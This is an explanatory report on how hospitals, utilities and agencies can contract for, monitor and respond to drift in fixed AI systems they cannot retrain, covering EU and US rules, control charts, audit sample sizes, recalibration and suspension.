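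The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its underlying model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the Omnibus adds fines for failing to do so. A deployer can ask the provider to confirm that such an agreement exists. The Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias and no other data will do, but no other party may access the data. A contract that sent a hospital's bias-test records to the developer would therefore fall outside this permission, so the hospital should plan to share summary results instead.

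### Missing updates and security support

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machines or in the cloud. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates that were within its control and needed to keep the product safe. A developer that fails to fix a dangerous model may therefore have to compensate an injured patient.

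The directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates. It also covers only harm to individuals, so a hospital can't use it to recover the cost of extra staff or a replacement system. If a patient sues the hospital for negligence, the hospital will want a contract term that makes the developer share the cost. No court has yet had the chance to decide whether a model that has drifted counts as defective for lack of an update. The developer could argue that the hospital's new scanner caused the harm. A record showing that the hospital reported the fault and asked for a repair would weaken that argument, which is another reason to negotiate for logs. A deployer that fails to install an update weakens its own position, a particular risk for a utility that keeps its copy offline.

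The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to imposing a duty to update, but only for security. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. They must also tell buyers the period's end date. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, so a manufacturer could comply without retraining a forecasting model that has become inaccurate since a data centre joined the grid.

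The Act also excludes medical devices covered by the EU's device regulations, so a hospital can't cite the five-year minimum for its mammography AI. The hospital should write a support period into the contract instead.

### American federal rules

In the US, the most detailed purchasing rules apply to federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget published in April 2025, requires agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, including through terms on moving data and models elsewhere. It also calls for continued testing and monitoring, and for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Vendors may not train publicly available models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI and to stop using it if it does not meet minimum practices.

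These memoranda bind federal agencies such as Veterans Affairs, and vendors take on duties when they sign contracts with those agencies. A county hospital or a private water company does not have to ask for the same terms, but it can copy them. A vendor that has already accepted a term in a federal contract will find it harder to claim that the term is impossible to meet.

A 2024 federal rule on clinical decision software applies to companies whose electronic health record software is government-certified. If such a company supplies a predictive tool, it must let users see 31 facts about the tool, including its intended use, training data, performance and planned update frequency. The company may say it has no information for several items, including external validation. The rule does not require the tool to be accurate or the company to repair it, and it does not cover developers who sell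 a tool separately from certified record software.

In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. A hospital should check which version of the rule is in force and put the list in its contract either way, because a contractual duty to disclose would still apply if the rule were repealed.

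## Monitoring a system whose inside cannot be seen

A system that passes its local test can get worse a month later, and the deployer has to notice this without access to the model's parameters. The deployer can monitor the input data, the system's scores and alerts, the cases where staff or a second model disagree with the system, and what eventually happens to the patients, pumps or claimants. Input data are available immediately but are only weak evidence of harm. Outcomes are the best evidence, but in cancer screening they can take years to appear.

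| What the deployer watches | Typical delay | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Minutes to weeks | Broken data feeds, new equipment, a different mix of patients | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Outputs | Days to weeks | A jump or fall in the number of alerts | Lost accuracy when the number of alerts stays steady |
| Disagreement | Minutes to weeks | Errors on individual cases | Mistakes that the system and its checker share |
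| Outcomes | Hours to years | Lost accuracy, including in subgroups | Correct warnings that led to successful treatment |

### Inputs

The easiest checks are simple counts that software can record, such as how many cases arrive each hour, how many lack a field and how many have impossible values. If a laboratory feed switches units, these counts will usually reveal it the same day. Logging each scanner's software version would have drawn attention to the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate.

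Detecting subtler changes requires a statistical test. The deployer keeps a reference set of cases from when it validated the system and compares recent cases with it. For images, software compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, then tests whether the old and new lists could plausibly come from the same population. Researchers call such tests label-free because they don't require knowing the correct diagnoses.

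In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested methods for detecting data drift on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The patients clearly changed during the first wave, but the average AUC of the team's classifier, which covered 14 abnormalities, barely moved. A label-free test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the start and end of the wave, though late.

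The team also artificially changed the mix of patients. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in inpatients or in patients aged 65 and over had to reach 30% before the test detected it. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week would need four weeks to collect 4,000, and one that takes 100 a week would need nine months.

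A test that used only the classifier's outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined test, which is useful to a deployer that receives scores but has no staff who can build image-compression software.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, examined whether the changes that such tests detect make a model less accurate. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their test, which also compared model outputs, raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). The change in BNP testing reduced the model's AUC by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. The change in D-dimer testing reduced it by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and 0.11 for those with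 cancers. An average over all patients would largely hide these losses.

The same test detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. It also detected none when the researchers compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, although a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020. A deployer that compared only whole years could miss a short, sharp change.

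Subasri and colleagues report that, in Toronto, retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it locked. This figure is probably an error. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance, but the paper reports 0.75 to 0.87 for it in the main diagnostic groups. Even if the figure were correct, a deployer that can't retrain its model couldn't achieve this gain.

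An input alarm is therefore a reason to look for harm, but not evidence of it. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, examines what action is justified when one signal changes and another does not. Kore and colleagues suggest using the alarm to decide when to pay for a proper re-test. For example, a hospital might have radiologists label 200 recent images after each alarm, which would cost much less than labelling images every week. The hospital would still need some routine checks, because input tests can miss concept drift, such as when a court's text-message reminders change how often people miss hearings.

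### Outputs and control limits

The simplest output to watch is the share of cases the system flags. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, plots this share each week between two limits:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the usual share and n is the number of cases in a week. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the share varies by chance. If a system usually flags 8% of 1,000 cases a week, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points and the limits are about 5.4% and 10.6%. The deployer investigates if the system flags fewer than 55 cases or more than 105. If nothing has changed, such a week should occur by chance about once in seven years.

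That estimate assumes that cases are independent and the underlying rate is constant, but real workloads also vary with holidays and flu seasons. If the weekly share typically varies by 1.2 points instead of 0.86, the same limits will produce between one and two false alarms a year. A deployer should check the formula against its own past data, ideally a full year, before relying on it.

For a small deployer with 100 cases a week, the upper limit is 16.1% and the lower limit is below zero, so the number of alerts could double or fall to zero without crossing either limit. Such a deployer can chart monthly figures instead and require someone to investigate any week without an alert.

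Even with 1,000 cases a week, a system can lose much of its accuracy while the share of cases it flags stays within the limits. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, and the system catches 40 of them and raises 40 false alarms, so it flags 8% of cases. If its sensitivity then falls from 80% to 50%, it will catch 25 and still raise 40 false alarms. It will miss 15 more patients every week, but it will still flag 6.5% of cases, which is well within the limits.

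A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up the weekly shortfalls. In this example the shortfall is 1.5 points a week. If the chart ignores the first 0.4 points of each week's shortfall as noise, its total grows by about 1.1 points a week and passes a limit of 3.5 in the fourth week. By then the system has missed about 60 extra patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several studies that use CUSUM charts on clinical AI, but only a few reports on monitoring in actual operation.

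Outputs can also stay the same while accuracy declines. At the VA, fewer patients were going into hospital, but neither the share of patients flagged nor the average prediction would have revealed this. In other cases, the outputs change even though the model is not at fault. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a new mix of patients can put more people over a treatment threshold even if the model ranks them as well as before.

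### Disagreement with a second model

A deployer can also train other models to do the same task and count how often they disagree with the product. In the Stanford preprint *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this on an FDA-cleared program that looks for bleeding in the brain. They trained five models of different designs to read each CT scan alongside the program. The method needs only the program's yes-or-no answer, so a deployer can use it without seeing inside the product.

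| 2,919 scans | Program right | Program wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong on 592 scans, and all five models made the same mistake on 138 of them (23%). Most of those 138 scans showed a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. A second model gives the least protection on cases that are hard for every model, and a new scanner could cause errors in the program and all five models at once.

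The researchers suggest that radiologists can trust the program more when all five models agree with it. Even then it was wrong on about one scan in 12, although that share would differ in a hospital with fewer bleeds.

Treating every disagreement as an alarm would produce too many false alarms, because the program was right in about two-thirds of those cases. The team set stricter rules. It marked a reported bleed as doubtful if two or fewer of the five models agreed, and a clear scan only if none did. For scans the program called clear, the value of the warnings depended on how common bleeds were. At 30%, roughly the rate in Stanford's emergency patients, correcting the flagged errors would improve accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of cases. At 5%, the outpatient rate, the improvement would be 0.41% and the false alarm rate 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists would correct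 every error the method flagged.

Few hospitals could build such a monitor alone, but a university hospital could build one and share it. The Stanford team trained its monitor on 18,370 labelled scans and found that the benefit of more data levelled off at about 10,000. Fang and colleagues also propose tracking the level of agreement over months as a sign of drift, but they have not yet tested this.

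### Disagreement with staff

Staff already check the output of many systems, and recording each override takes no extra work. The deployer can chart overrides by ward, shift and model version, just as it charts alerts. A sudden rise is worth investigating, but a fall is ambiguous because staff may agree with the system more often or may have stopped checking it.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical devices. He questioned how much protection nominal human review gives. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI has read, but if the clinician only glances at each one, the hospital doesn't know how many serious errors the review catches.

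To get an independent opinion, a healthcare provider can hide the system's answer on a random sample of cases, perhaps one in 50, until the clinician has recorded a judgement. This doesn't delay anyone's care by much. Asking staff for feedback on every case works less well. Participants in 2025 workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy.

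### Auditing an autonomous system

If a program reports normal chest X-rays by itself, there is no radiologist's reading to compare with its own. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, examine this prospect for the UK, where the law still requires a person to sign off each report. Hospitals usually check quality through discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' readings, but these would no longer be possible. Reports of harm would be a poor substitute because hospitals report few of the incidents involving medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the program called normal.

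The size of the selection determines what the audit can prove. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule for an audit that finds none:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of 300 X-rays finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the program signs off 40,000 X-rays a year, that would mean up to 400 missed abnormalities. An audit of 3,000 without a miss lowers the upper limit to about 0.1%, or 40 missed abnormalities a year. If the audit of 300 finds one miss, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

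The miss rate here is the share of signed-off X-rays that are in fact abnormal, not the share of abnormal X-rays that the program misses. If the same hospital took 30,000 abnormal X-rays in a year, 400 misses would mean a sensitivity of 98.7%, which sounds much more reassuring than 400 patients with a wrong report. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99%, but at those settings the programs recognised only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays.

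An audit of 300 cases spread over a year is also slow to catch a sudden fault, because it checks only 25 cases a month. If a scanner upgrade raised the miss rate to 5%, the first month's audit would have a 28% chance of finding no misses, while the program missed about 170 abnormalities. The hospital should audit far more cases in the weeks after any equipment change. It can also add cases with borderline scores, as long as it reports them separately from the random ones.

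Auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only 80% of the abnormalities that the program missed, a clean audit of 300 is consistent with a miss rate of 1.25%. Radiologists who know that the program has already called an image normal may look less carefully, so the hospital should mix the audit cases into their ordinary lists. This would also help radiologists keep their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like, which Nash and colleagues worry they may lose if they see only abnormal ones.

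Before the audit starts, the hospital has to define "normal". Some studies' definitions exclude any chronic change or anatomical variation, while others allow minor findings. Without an agreed definition, one auditor could count an old scar as a missed abnormality and another could not.

The audit uses some of the time the hospital bought the program to save. At two minutes an image, reading 3,000 images takes 100 hours, compared with 1,333 hours for all 40,000. A hospital that can't spare the time for an audit therefore has a weak case for running the program unsupervised.

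### Outcomes that successful treatment changes

Outcomes are the most direct measure of accuracy, and for some systems they arrive quickly. An electricity company knows by the next day how far its forecast was from actual demand, so it has little need for label-free tests. It can also compare the AI's error with a crude forecast's, such as one that uses demand at the same hour last week. In medicine, outcomes take longer, and the system may change them.

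Suppose a model watches 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. It flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If staff then respond to every alert and prevent half of the 80 cases, the records look like this:

| Measure | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff prevent half the flagged cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 150 | 40 of 150 |
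| Positive predictive value | 53% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 850 | 20 of 850 |

The model is the same in both columns. A hospital that requires a sensitivity of at least 75% would conclude that the system had failed and might switch off an alert that had spared 40 patients. If the developer retrained the model on these records, the new version could learn to rate the patients most in need of help as low risk.

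Tracking the unflagged patients in the bottom row of the table is a partial remedy that harms no one. Alerts have little effect on these patients' care, so they do little to distort their outcomes. If the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate rises from 2.4% to 4%, successful treatment of flagged patients can't be the explanation. But this figure can't show whether the alerts themselves are still right.

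To measure that directly, the hospital can withhold alerts from a random group of patients and see what happens to them. The comparison is fair, but some patients lose a useful warning. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 patients who deteriorate. The model would have flagged 200 of them, and treatment would have saved 100 of those from deteriorating. With a margin of 10 points, the number who would have been saved falls to about 25. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they help, and an ethics committee should agree in advance when to stop. The team that randomly withheld Epic's sepsis warning stopped after five months.

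Another remedy uses flagged patients whom staff did not treat, perhaps because the ward was busy. The analyst gives each of them extra weight to represent similar patients who were treated. The hospital doesn't have to withhold any alerts, but the method works only if the records show why staff did not treat a patient. If nurses tend to skip patients who look well and don't record that reason, the model will seem less accurate than it is. The better a hospital responds to alerts, the fewer untreated patients the analyst has to study.

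A third option is for independent clinicians to review the records of flagged patients who recovered and judge, without seeing the score, whether each patient was becoming ill when the alert came. This takes time and relies on opinion, but a small hospital can do it with 50 records. None of these methods fully separates the effects of treatment from those of drift. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, working out how much each cause contributes to a decline is an open problem.

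### Setting alarms and deciding who acts

A deployer can set two sets of limits on each chart, one for warnings and one for action. In the example with a usual flag rate of 8%, it might place the warning limits two standard errors from that rate, at about 6.3% and 9.7%, and the action limits three standard errors away. Chance alone would produce two or three warnings a year, which is acceptable if each leads only to a quick check of the data feed. Crossing an action limit should trigger a stronger response, such as an urgent review of recent cases or a switch to the fallback.

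False alarms increase with the number of charts. A hospital with 20 AI systems and five charts for each would get about 14 false action alarms and more than 200 false warnings a year, even if every system worked perfectly. Separate charts for each age group and ward would add more. The hospital can reduce the number by requiring two warnings in a row, but it will then notice real problems a week later. For a system that could kill someone, earlier detection is probably worth the extra false alarms.

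Statistical limits also have to reflect practical importance. In a population as large as the VA's, a rise of 0.3 points in the false positive rate is statistically clear but may not justify stopping anything, while in a small clinic a dangerous change may never reach statistical significance. Rotalinti and colleagues therefore recommend choosing limits according to the harm involved. Some extra false positives may be tolerable in a screening programme, whereas a small rise in missed cases can be serious in a triage system. The deployer can express the action limit as a number of extra missed patients per month, then calculate how many cases it needs to detect an increase of that size.

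When an alarm goes off, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether accuracy has fallen, then whether the population or equipment has changed, and finally how staff label outcomes. This order is sensible for finding the cause, but if outcomes take weeks to arrive, the deployer should start with the data feed and recent equipment changes, which someone can check within an hour.

Someone must also have the power to act. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the system on one case, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. The clinician on duty can override it, but a hospital needs a named person for each of the other two decisions, including at night and at weekends. A drill will show whether staff know whom to call. The person who decides on a restart should preferably not be the executive who championed the purchase. *Managing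 a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, is named after the situation where nobody clearly has such duties.

### The gaps in NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviews the state of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is mainly about generative AI, although many of its findings apply to other systems. It lists problems but does not tell deployers how to solve them.

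Several of the gaps affect deployers of fixed systems directly.

- **Standards.** Practitioners have no trusted guidelines for monitoring methods, and often don't know what to measure or which commercial tools anyone has assessed.
- **Baselines.** Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline for performance, and said that deployers need to set how large a deviation should trigger a review.
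- **Correct answers.** The labels needed to measure accuracy are often late, expensive or unavailable.
- **Information.** Deployers can't see how outside applications use their data, while developers don't know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them.
- **Incentives.** Companies gain little from reporting incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary.
- **Incident reports.** Each public database has its own criteria, and reporting depends heavily on what reaches the news.

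A deployer can close the second gap alone, because its local validation and silent trial supply the baseline. It can partly close the third with random audits. Closing the others depends on developers, regulators or other deployers. The workshops also did not settle how often to monitor or who should do it, and one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

The report shows which problems practitioners find important, but it does not measure how common they are. Workshop participants raised human factors, such as how people's behaviour changes as they use a system, relatively more often than the papers did. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject. Deployers are well placed to study it, since they can watch their own staff at work.

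### The ECRI programme

On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced a contract with the FDA to track how AI medical devices perform in American hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI (2026) says it will recruit hospitals across the country, analyse 12 months of data from the devices they use and publish the results on web dashboards. It will also test some devices in its own laboratory. Separately, ECRI has extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

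The public dashboards could let small hospitals compare a product's local results with those at similar hospitals, which they cannot do now. For the comparison to be useful, the dashboards would need to separate results by model version, threshold and type of hospital. ECRI has promised clear performance measures but has not yet published them. It also has to solve the problems that each hospital faces alone, including late outcomes and the effects of treatment.

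Hospitals should not wait for the results. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months of data start after that, the full analysis can't appear before spring 2028. The hospitals that volunteer will probably have better records and more analysts than average, so a product may do worse elsewhere. Even a complete dashboard would show only how a device performed over past months, so it would not alert a hospital that its own data feed had broken the night before.

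### Local, developer-run and national monitoring

The deployer sees the most because it has the inputs, the overrides and the outcomes, and it knows when a scanner changed. It can also stop the system the same day, although it can't repair the model. But it has few cases to judge from, and it has its own reasons to ignore problems. An executive may have promised savings, and stopping the system may require staff who aren't available. In the UK, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, so a hospital that relied on autonomous reporting would be under pressure to believe the program was still working.

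A developer can compare many customers and may notice a fault that no single hospital has enough cases to find. It is also the only party that can retrain the model. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that emerging regulatory guidance gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring drift. But a developer may receive no outcomes at all, especially from copies that run offline. It also has the strongest reason to overlook faults, because confirming one can lead to an expensive repair, lost sales or a recall. Liability and reputation give it a reason to look for them, especially when customers would find them anyway.

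National monitoring can detect smaller changes than local monitoring because it pools more cases. If 50 hospitals each contribute 1,000 cases a week, the control limits around a flag rate of 8% narrow to about 7.6% and 8.4%. A failure at one hospital may not show in the pooled figure, so the programme has to chart each site as well. ECRI can publish what it finds, but only the FDA can use regulatory powers against a manufacturer. Neither sells the devices, which makes their findings more credible than a developer's. However, the FDA authorised the devices, so bad results could reflect on its own reviews. Public dashboards make such results harder to ignore.

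Local monitoring has to come first, because only the deployer can connect an alert to what then happened to the patient and stop the system before the next patient arrives. A hospital may be tempted to ignore signs of trouble, so it can have someone outside the department that uses the system run the charts and report to the board. It can also send its weekly counts of cases, alerts, overrides and confirmed misses to both the developer and a national programme. The developer then can't plausibly deny knowing about a decline, and both recipients would notice if the hospital stopped counting when the figures got worse.

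## What to do when a system declines and cannot be repaired

When monitoring confirms that a system has got worse, only the developer can repair the model, and the repair may take months or never happen. The deployer still controls much of what surrounds the model, including which cases it handles and what staff do with its output. The deployer has eight possible responses, listed from mildest to strongest.

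| Response | When it fits | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the old input | A change in the data feed caused the decline | The old source, or software that converts the new data |
| Move the threshold | The system still ranks cases well but raises too many or too few alerts | Access to the setting |
| Recalibrate the scores | The ranking holds but the probabilities are too high or too low | Raw scores and enough recent outcomes |
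| Exclude a group or setting | The errors are confined to certain patients, machines or sites | Someone else to handle those cases |
| Send uncertain cases to people | Most errors fall near the threshold | Staff time |
| Reduce the system to advice | Staff can recognise its errors | A person who must approve each action |
| Suspend | The system has crossed an action limit and nothing milder is safe | A tested fallback |
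| Retire | No repair is coming, or upkeep costs more than the system is worth | A permanent replacement |

A deployer doesn't have to work through these in order. If a system could kill someone and nobody knows why it is failing, the deployer should suspend it before looking for the cause.

### Restoring inputs and moving thresholds

Some input changes are easy to reverse. If a laboratory switches units, software in the data feed can convert the results before they reach the model. A scanner upgrade is harder to undo, because the new software may also fix a security flaw or give radiologists better images.

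A new threshold helps only if the system still ranks cases well. Kelly and colleagues could reduce recalls at two London screening services with a stricter threshold because the AI ranked cases as well as it had on the older images, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts on both. If the ranking had been poor, reducing false alarms this way would have meant missing many more cancers.

Even good thresholds may leave staff with too much work. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* set a separate threshold for each of three types of machine, which cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third. But radiologists discuss flagged mammograms at consensus meetings, and the AI would still have at least doubled the share they had to discuss. The AI also still performed worse overall than two human readers with a consensus meeting.

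### Recalibrating the scores

Suppose a hospital's model predicts an average risk of 20%, but only 12% of recent patients had the outcome. The simplest recalibration lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the patient's predicted risk.

1. The average prediction of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39.
2. The observed risk of 12% has odds of 0.136 and log-odds of −1.99.
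3. The difference is about −0.61, so the hospital subtracts 0.61 from every patient's log-odds.
4. A patient with a score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Subtracting 0.61 gives −1.45, which is a probability of about 19%.

The same shift turns a score of 5% into about 3%, and one of 60% into 45%.

The figure of −0.61 is approximate, because the average probability doesn't move exactly in step with the log-odds. If half the patients had scores of 5% and half had 35%, the average would be 20%, but a shift of −0.61 would lower it to 12.7%, not 12%. Reaching 12% would take a shift of about −0.68. Statistical software can find the exact figure by fitting a single number, the intercept, to the recent outcomes.

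Recalibration can't restore a lost ability to rank patients, because it leaves them in the same order. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested models that predict heart and lung complications after lung surgery in Chinese patients. Recalibrating one model moved its intercept from −2.465 to −3.119, a shift close to the one in the example, but its AUC barely changed, from 0.694 to 0.695. Re-estimating all the model's weights raised the AUC only to 0.703.

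The effect of recalibration depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If it treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, recalibration has the same effect as raising the threshold on the old scores to 31%. If it flags the top tenth of patients, as the VA does, it will flag the same people as before. Recalibration could have corrected the VA's inflated probabilities in 2020, but it wouldn't have removed any false positives.

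Recalibration can correct the average prediction and still leave large errors for some patients. Suppose the risk fell to 4% for half of the hospital's patients and stayed at 20% for the other half. The overall risk would again be 12%, and the recalibrated model would predict an average risk of about 12% for the half whose risk was still 20%. The hospital should compare predicted and observed risk in each large group before it applies one correction to everyone.

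It also needs to know why the observed risk fell. If the risk fell because staff acted on the system's alerts and prevented cases, lower scores would mean fewer alerts, and some patients would lose the early treatment that had been protecting them.

### Recalibration compared with retraining

The research is fairly encouraging for deployers that can't retrain a system. When the outcome it predicts has become rarer or more common but the system still ranks cases as well as before, recalibration often works about as well as retraining, and works better than retraining when there are few recent outcomes to learn from.

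Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, took a score based on 14 items from a 2015 survey of American high school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys, up to 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four. With data from only 250 students, re-estimating all the weights lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and recalibration did better in all 50 repetitions. With 1,000 students, of whom about 100 would have reported an attempt, recalibration met the team's standard for accurate probabilities in 76–88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 it did so in 92–100%. The survey asked about attempts in the past year, so the score identifies students who report an attempt and doesn't predict future attempts.

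Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The death rate fell from 17.8% in 2007–2009 to 13.2% in 2010–2015. Refitting the model every quarter meant estimating 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, and the AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Quarterly recalibration, which estimated only one or two numbers, made the probabilities more accurate and left the AUC at 0.60. But a model with an AUC of 0.60 ranks patients' risk poorly, and none of the methods improved the AUC much.

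In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a statistical test favoured refitting over recalibration, but the practical difference was small. On later patients, the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.172 for the original model, 0.158 after recalibration and 0.157 after refitting.

Retraining matters much more when a model gets worse at ranking patients. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts whether a child in the emergency department will be admitted to hospital. When the model was left unchanged, its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the AUC was 0.838 in 2024, and monthly retraining did about as well over the whole period. A hospital that could only recalibrate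 the model would have been left with the poorer ranking.

Deployers should also avoid recalibrating on a fixed schedule. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating a model when the event rate had not changed made its calibration worse. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) found that periodic recalibration improved calibration on average but made it less stable over time. In the same study, a policy of acting only on signs of drift needed one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. Its average AUC was 0.641. Regular retraining averaged 0.661 but cost nearly four times as much on the study's scale. The deployer of a fixed system could do the two recalibrations but would need the developer for the retraining.

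### Narrowing what the system does

Sometimes a system fails mainly for certain patients, as the Toronto model did for those with nervous system diseases after one hospital changed its blood testing. A hospital could then stop using the predictions for those patients and keep using them for everyone else.

Staff can exclude a group only if they can identify its members before the system runs, for example by ward, diagnosis or type of scanner. The deployer should also confirm the failure on new cases, because if it checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect one to look worse by chance. The excluded patients still need care. If most of them are from one ethnic group and they have to wait an extra week for a human reader, the exclusion has replaced one inequality with another.

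Sending uncertain cases to people keeps more of the benefit, but it takes staff time. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with AI, with a panel to settle disagreements. Initial human readings fell by 46%, but the panel's readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32%. A deployer that counts more cases as uncertain will lose more of that saving.

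A system that has drifted can also send the wrong cases to staff. Suppose the hospital in the recalibration example sends cases with scores between 40% and 60% to staff because it considers them uncertain. Those patients' true risks are about 27% to 45%. Patients whose true risk is 50% score about 65%, so the system would decide their cases alone. The hospital should therefore recalibrate before it chooses the range. No range will catch the errors that a system makes with very high or very low scores.

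Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four kinds of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure:

- The system acts alone, within preset safety limits.
- The system acts while a person watches and can intervene.
- The system acts only after a person approves.
- People set the goals and limits, and the system works within them.

If a utility has operators approve the system's actions instead of only watching them, an inattentive operator delays an action rather than letting it through. Approval is impractical when the system has to act faster than a person can, as in Sharma and Pursiainen's example of balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. If the AI fails at such a task, conventional automation has to take over.

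A system restricted to giving advice can still cause harm, because biased advice can mislead the clinicians who make the decisions. Staff should know which errors to expect, and if nobody can describe those errors, suspending the system is safer.

### When a local fix changes who is legally responsible

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that alters a high-risk system can take over the developer's legal duties as "provider". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A benefits agency would do the last of these if it used a general chatbot to decide who receives a payment.

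The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Moving a threshold within the range given in the instructions should therefore not count. Retraining the model would probably count if the provider had not planned for it. It is less clear whether recalibrating the scores with the deployer's own software would count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines. Until they appear, a deployer can ask the developer to confirm in writing that a planned adjustment is within the developer's instructions.

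A deployer that becomes the provider of a particular system under the Act replaces the original developer in that role and takes over its duty to correct the system. The developer must still hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. It can also protect its trade secrets. A hospital might therefore become responsible for a model that it still can't retrain.

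A deployer also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person in charge. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

American device rules make a similar distinction. The FDA treats anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. A hospital that uses a threshold setting supplied by the manufacturer, within the labelled range, is only using the device. If it applies its own correction to the scores and gives clinicians the result, it is less clear whether the hospital has become a remanufacturer. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for their own practice from registering as manufacturers,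 but a large hospital group should take legal advice before relying on that exemption.

### Suspending or retiring a system

A deployer should suspend a system when it is doing more harm than the fallback would, or when it might be doing so and nobody can quickly check. It makes sense to retire the system when no repair is coming, or when keeping it safe takes more effort than the system saves.

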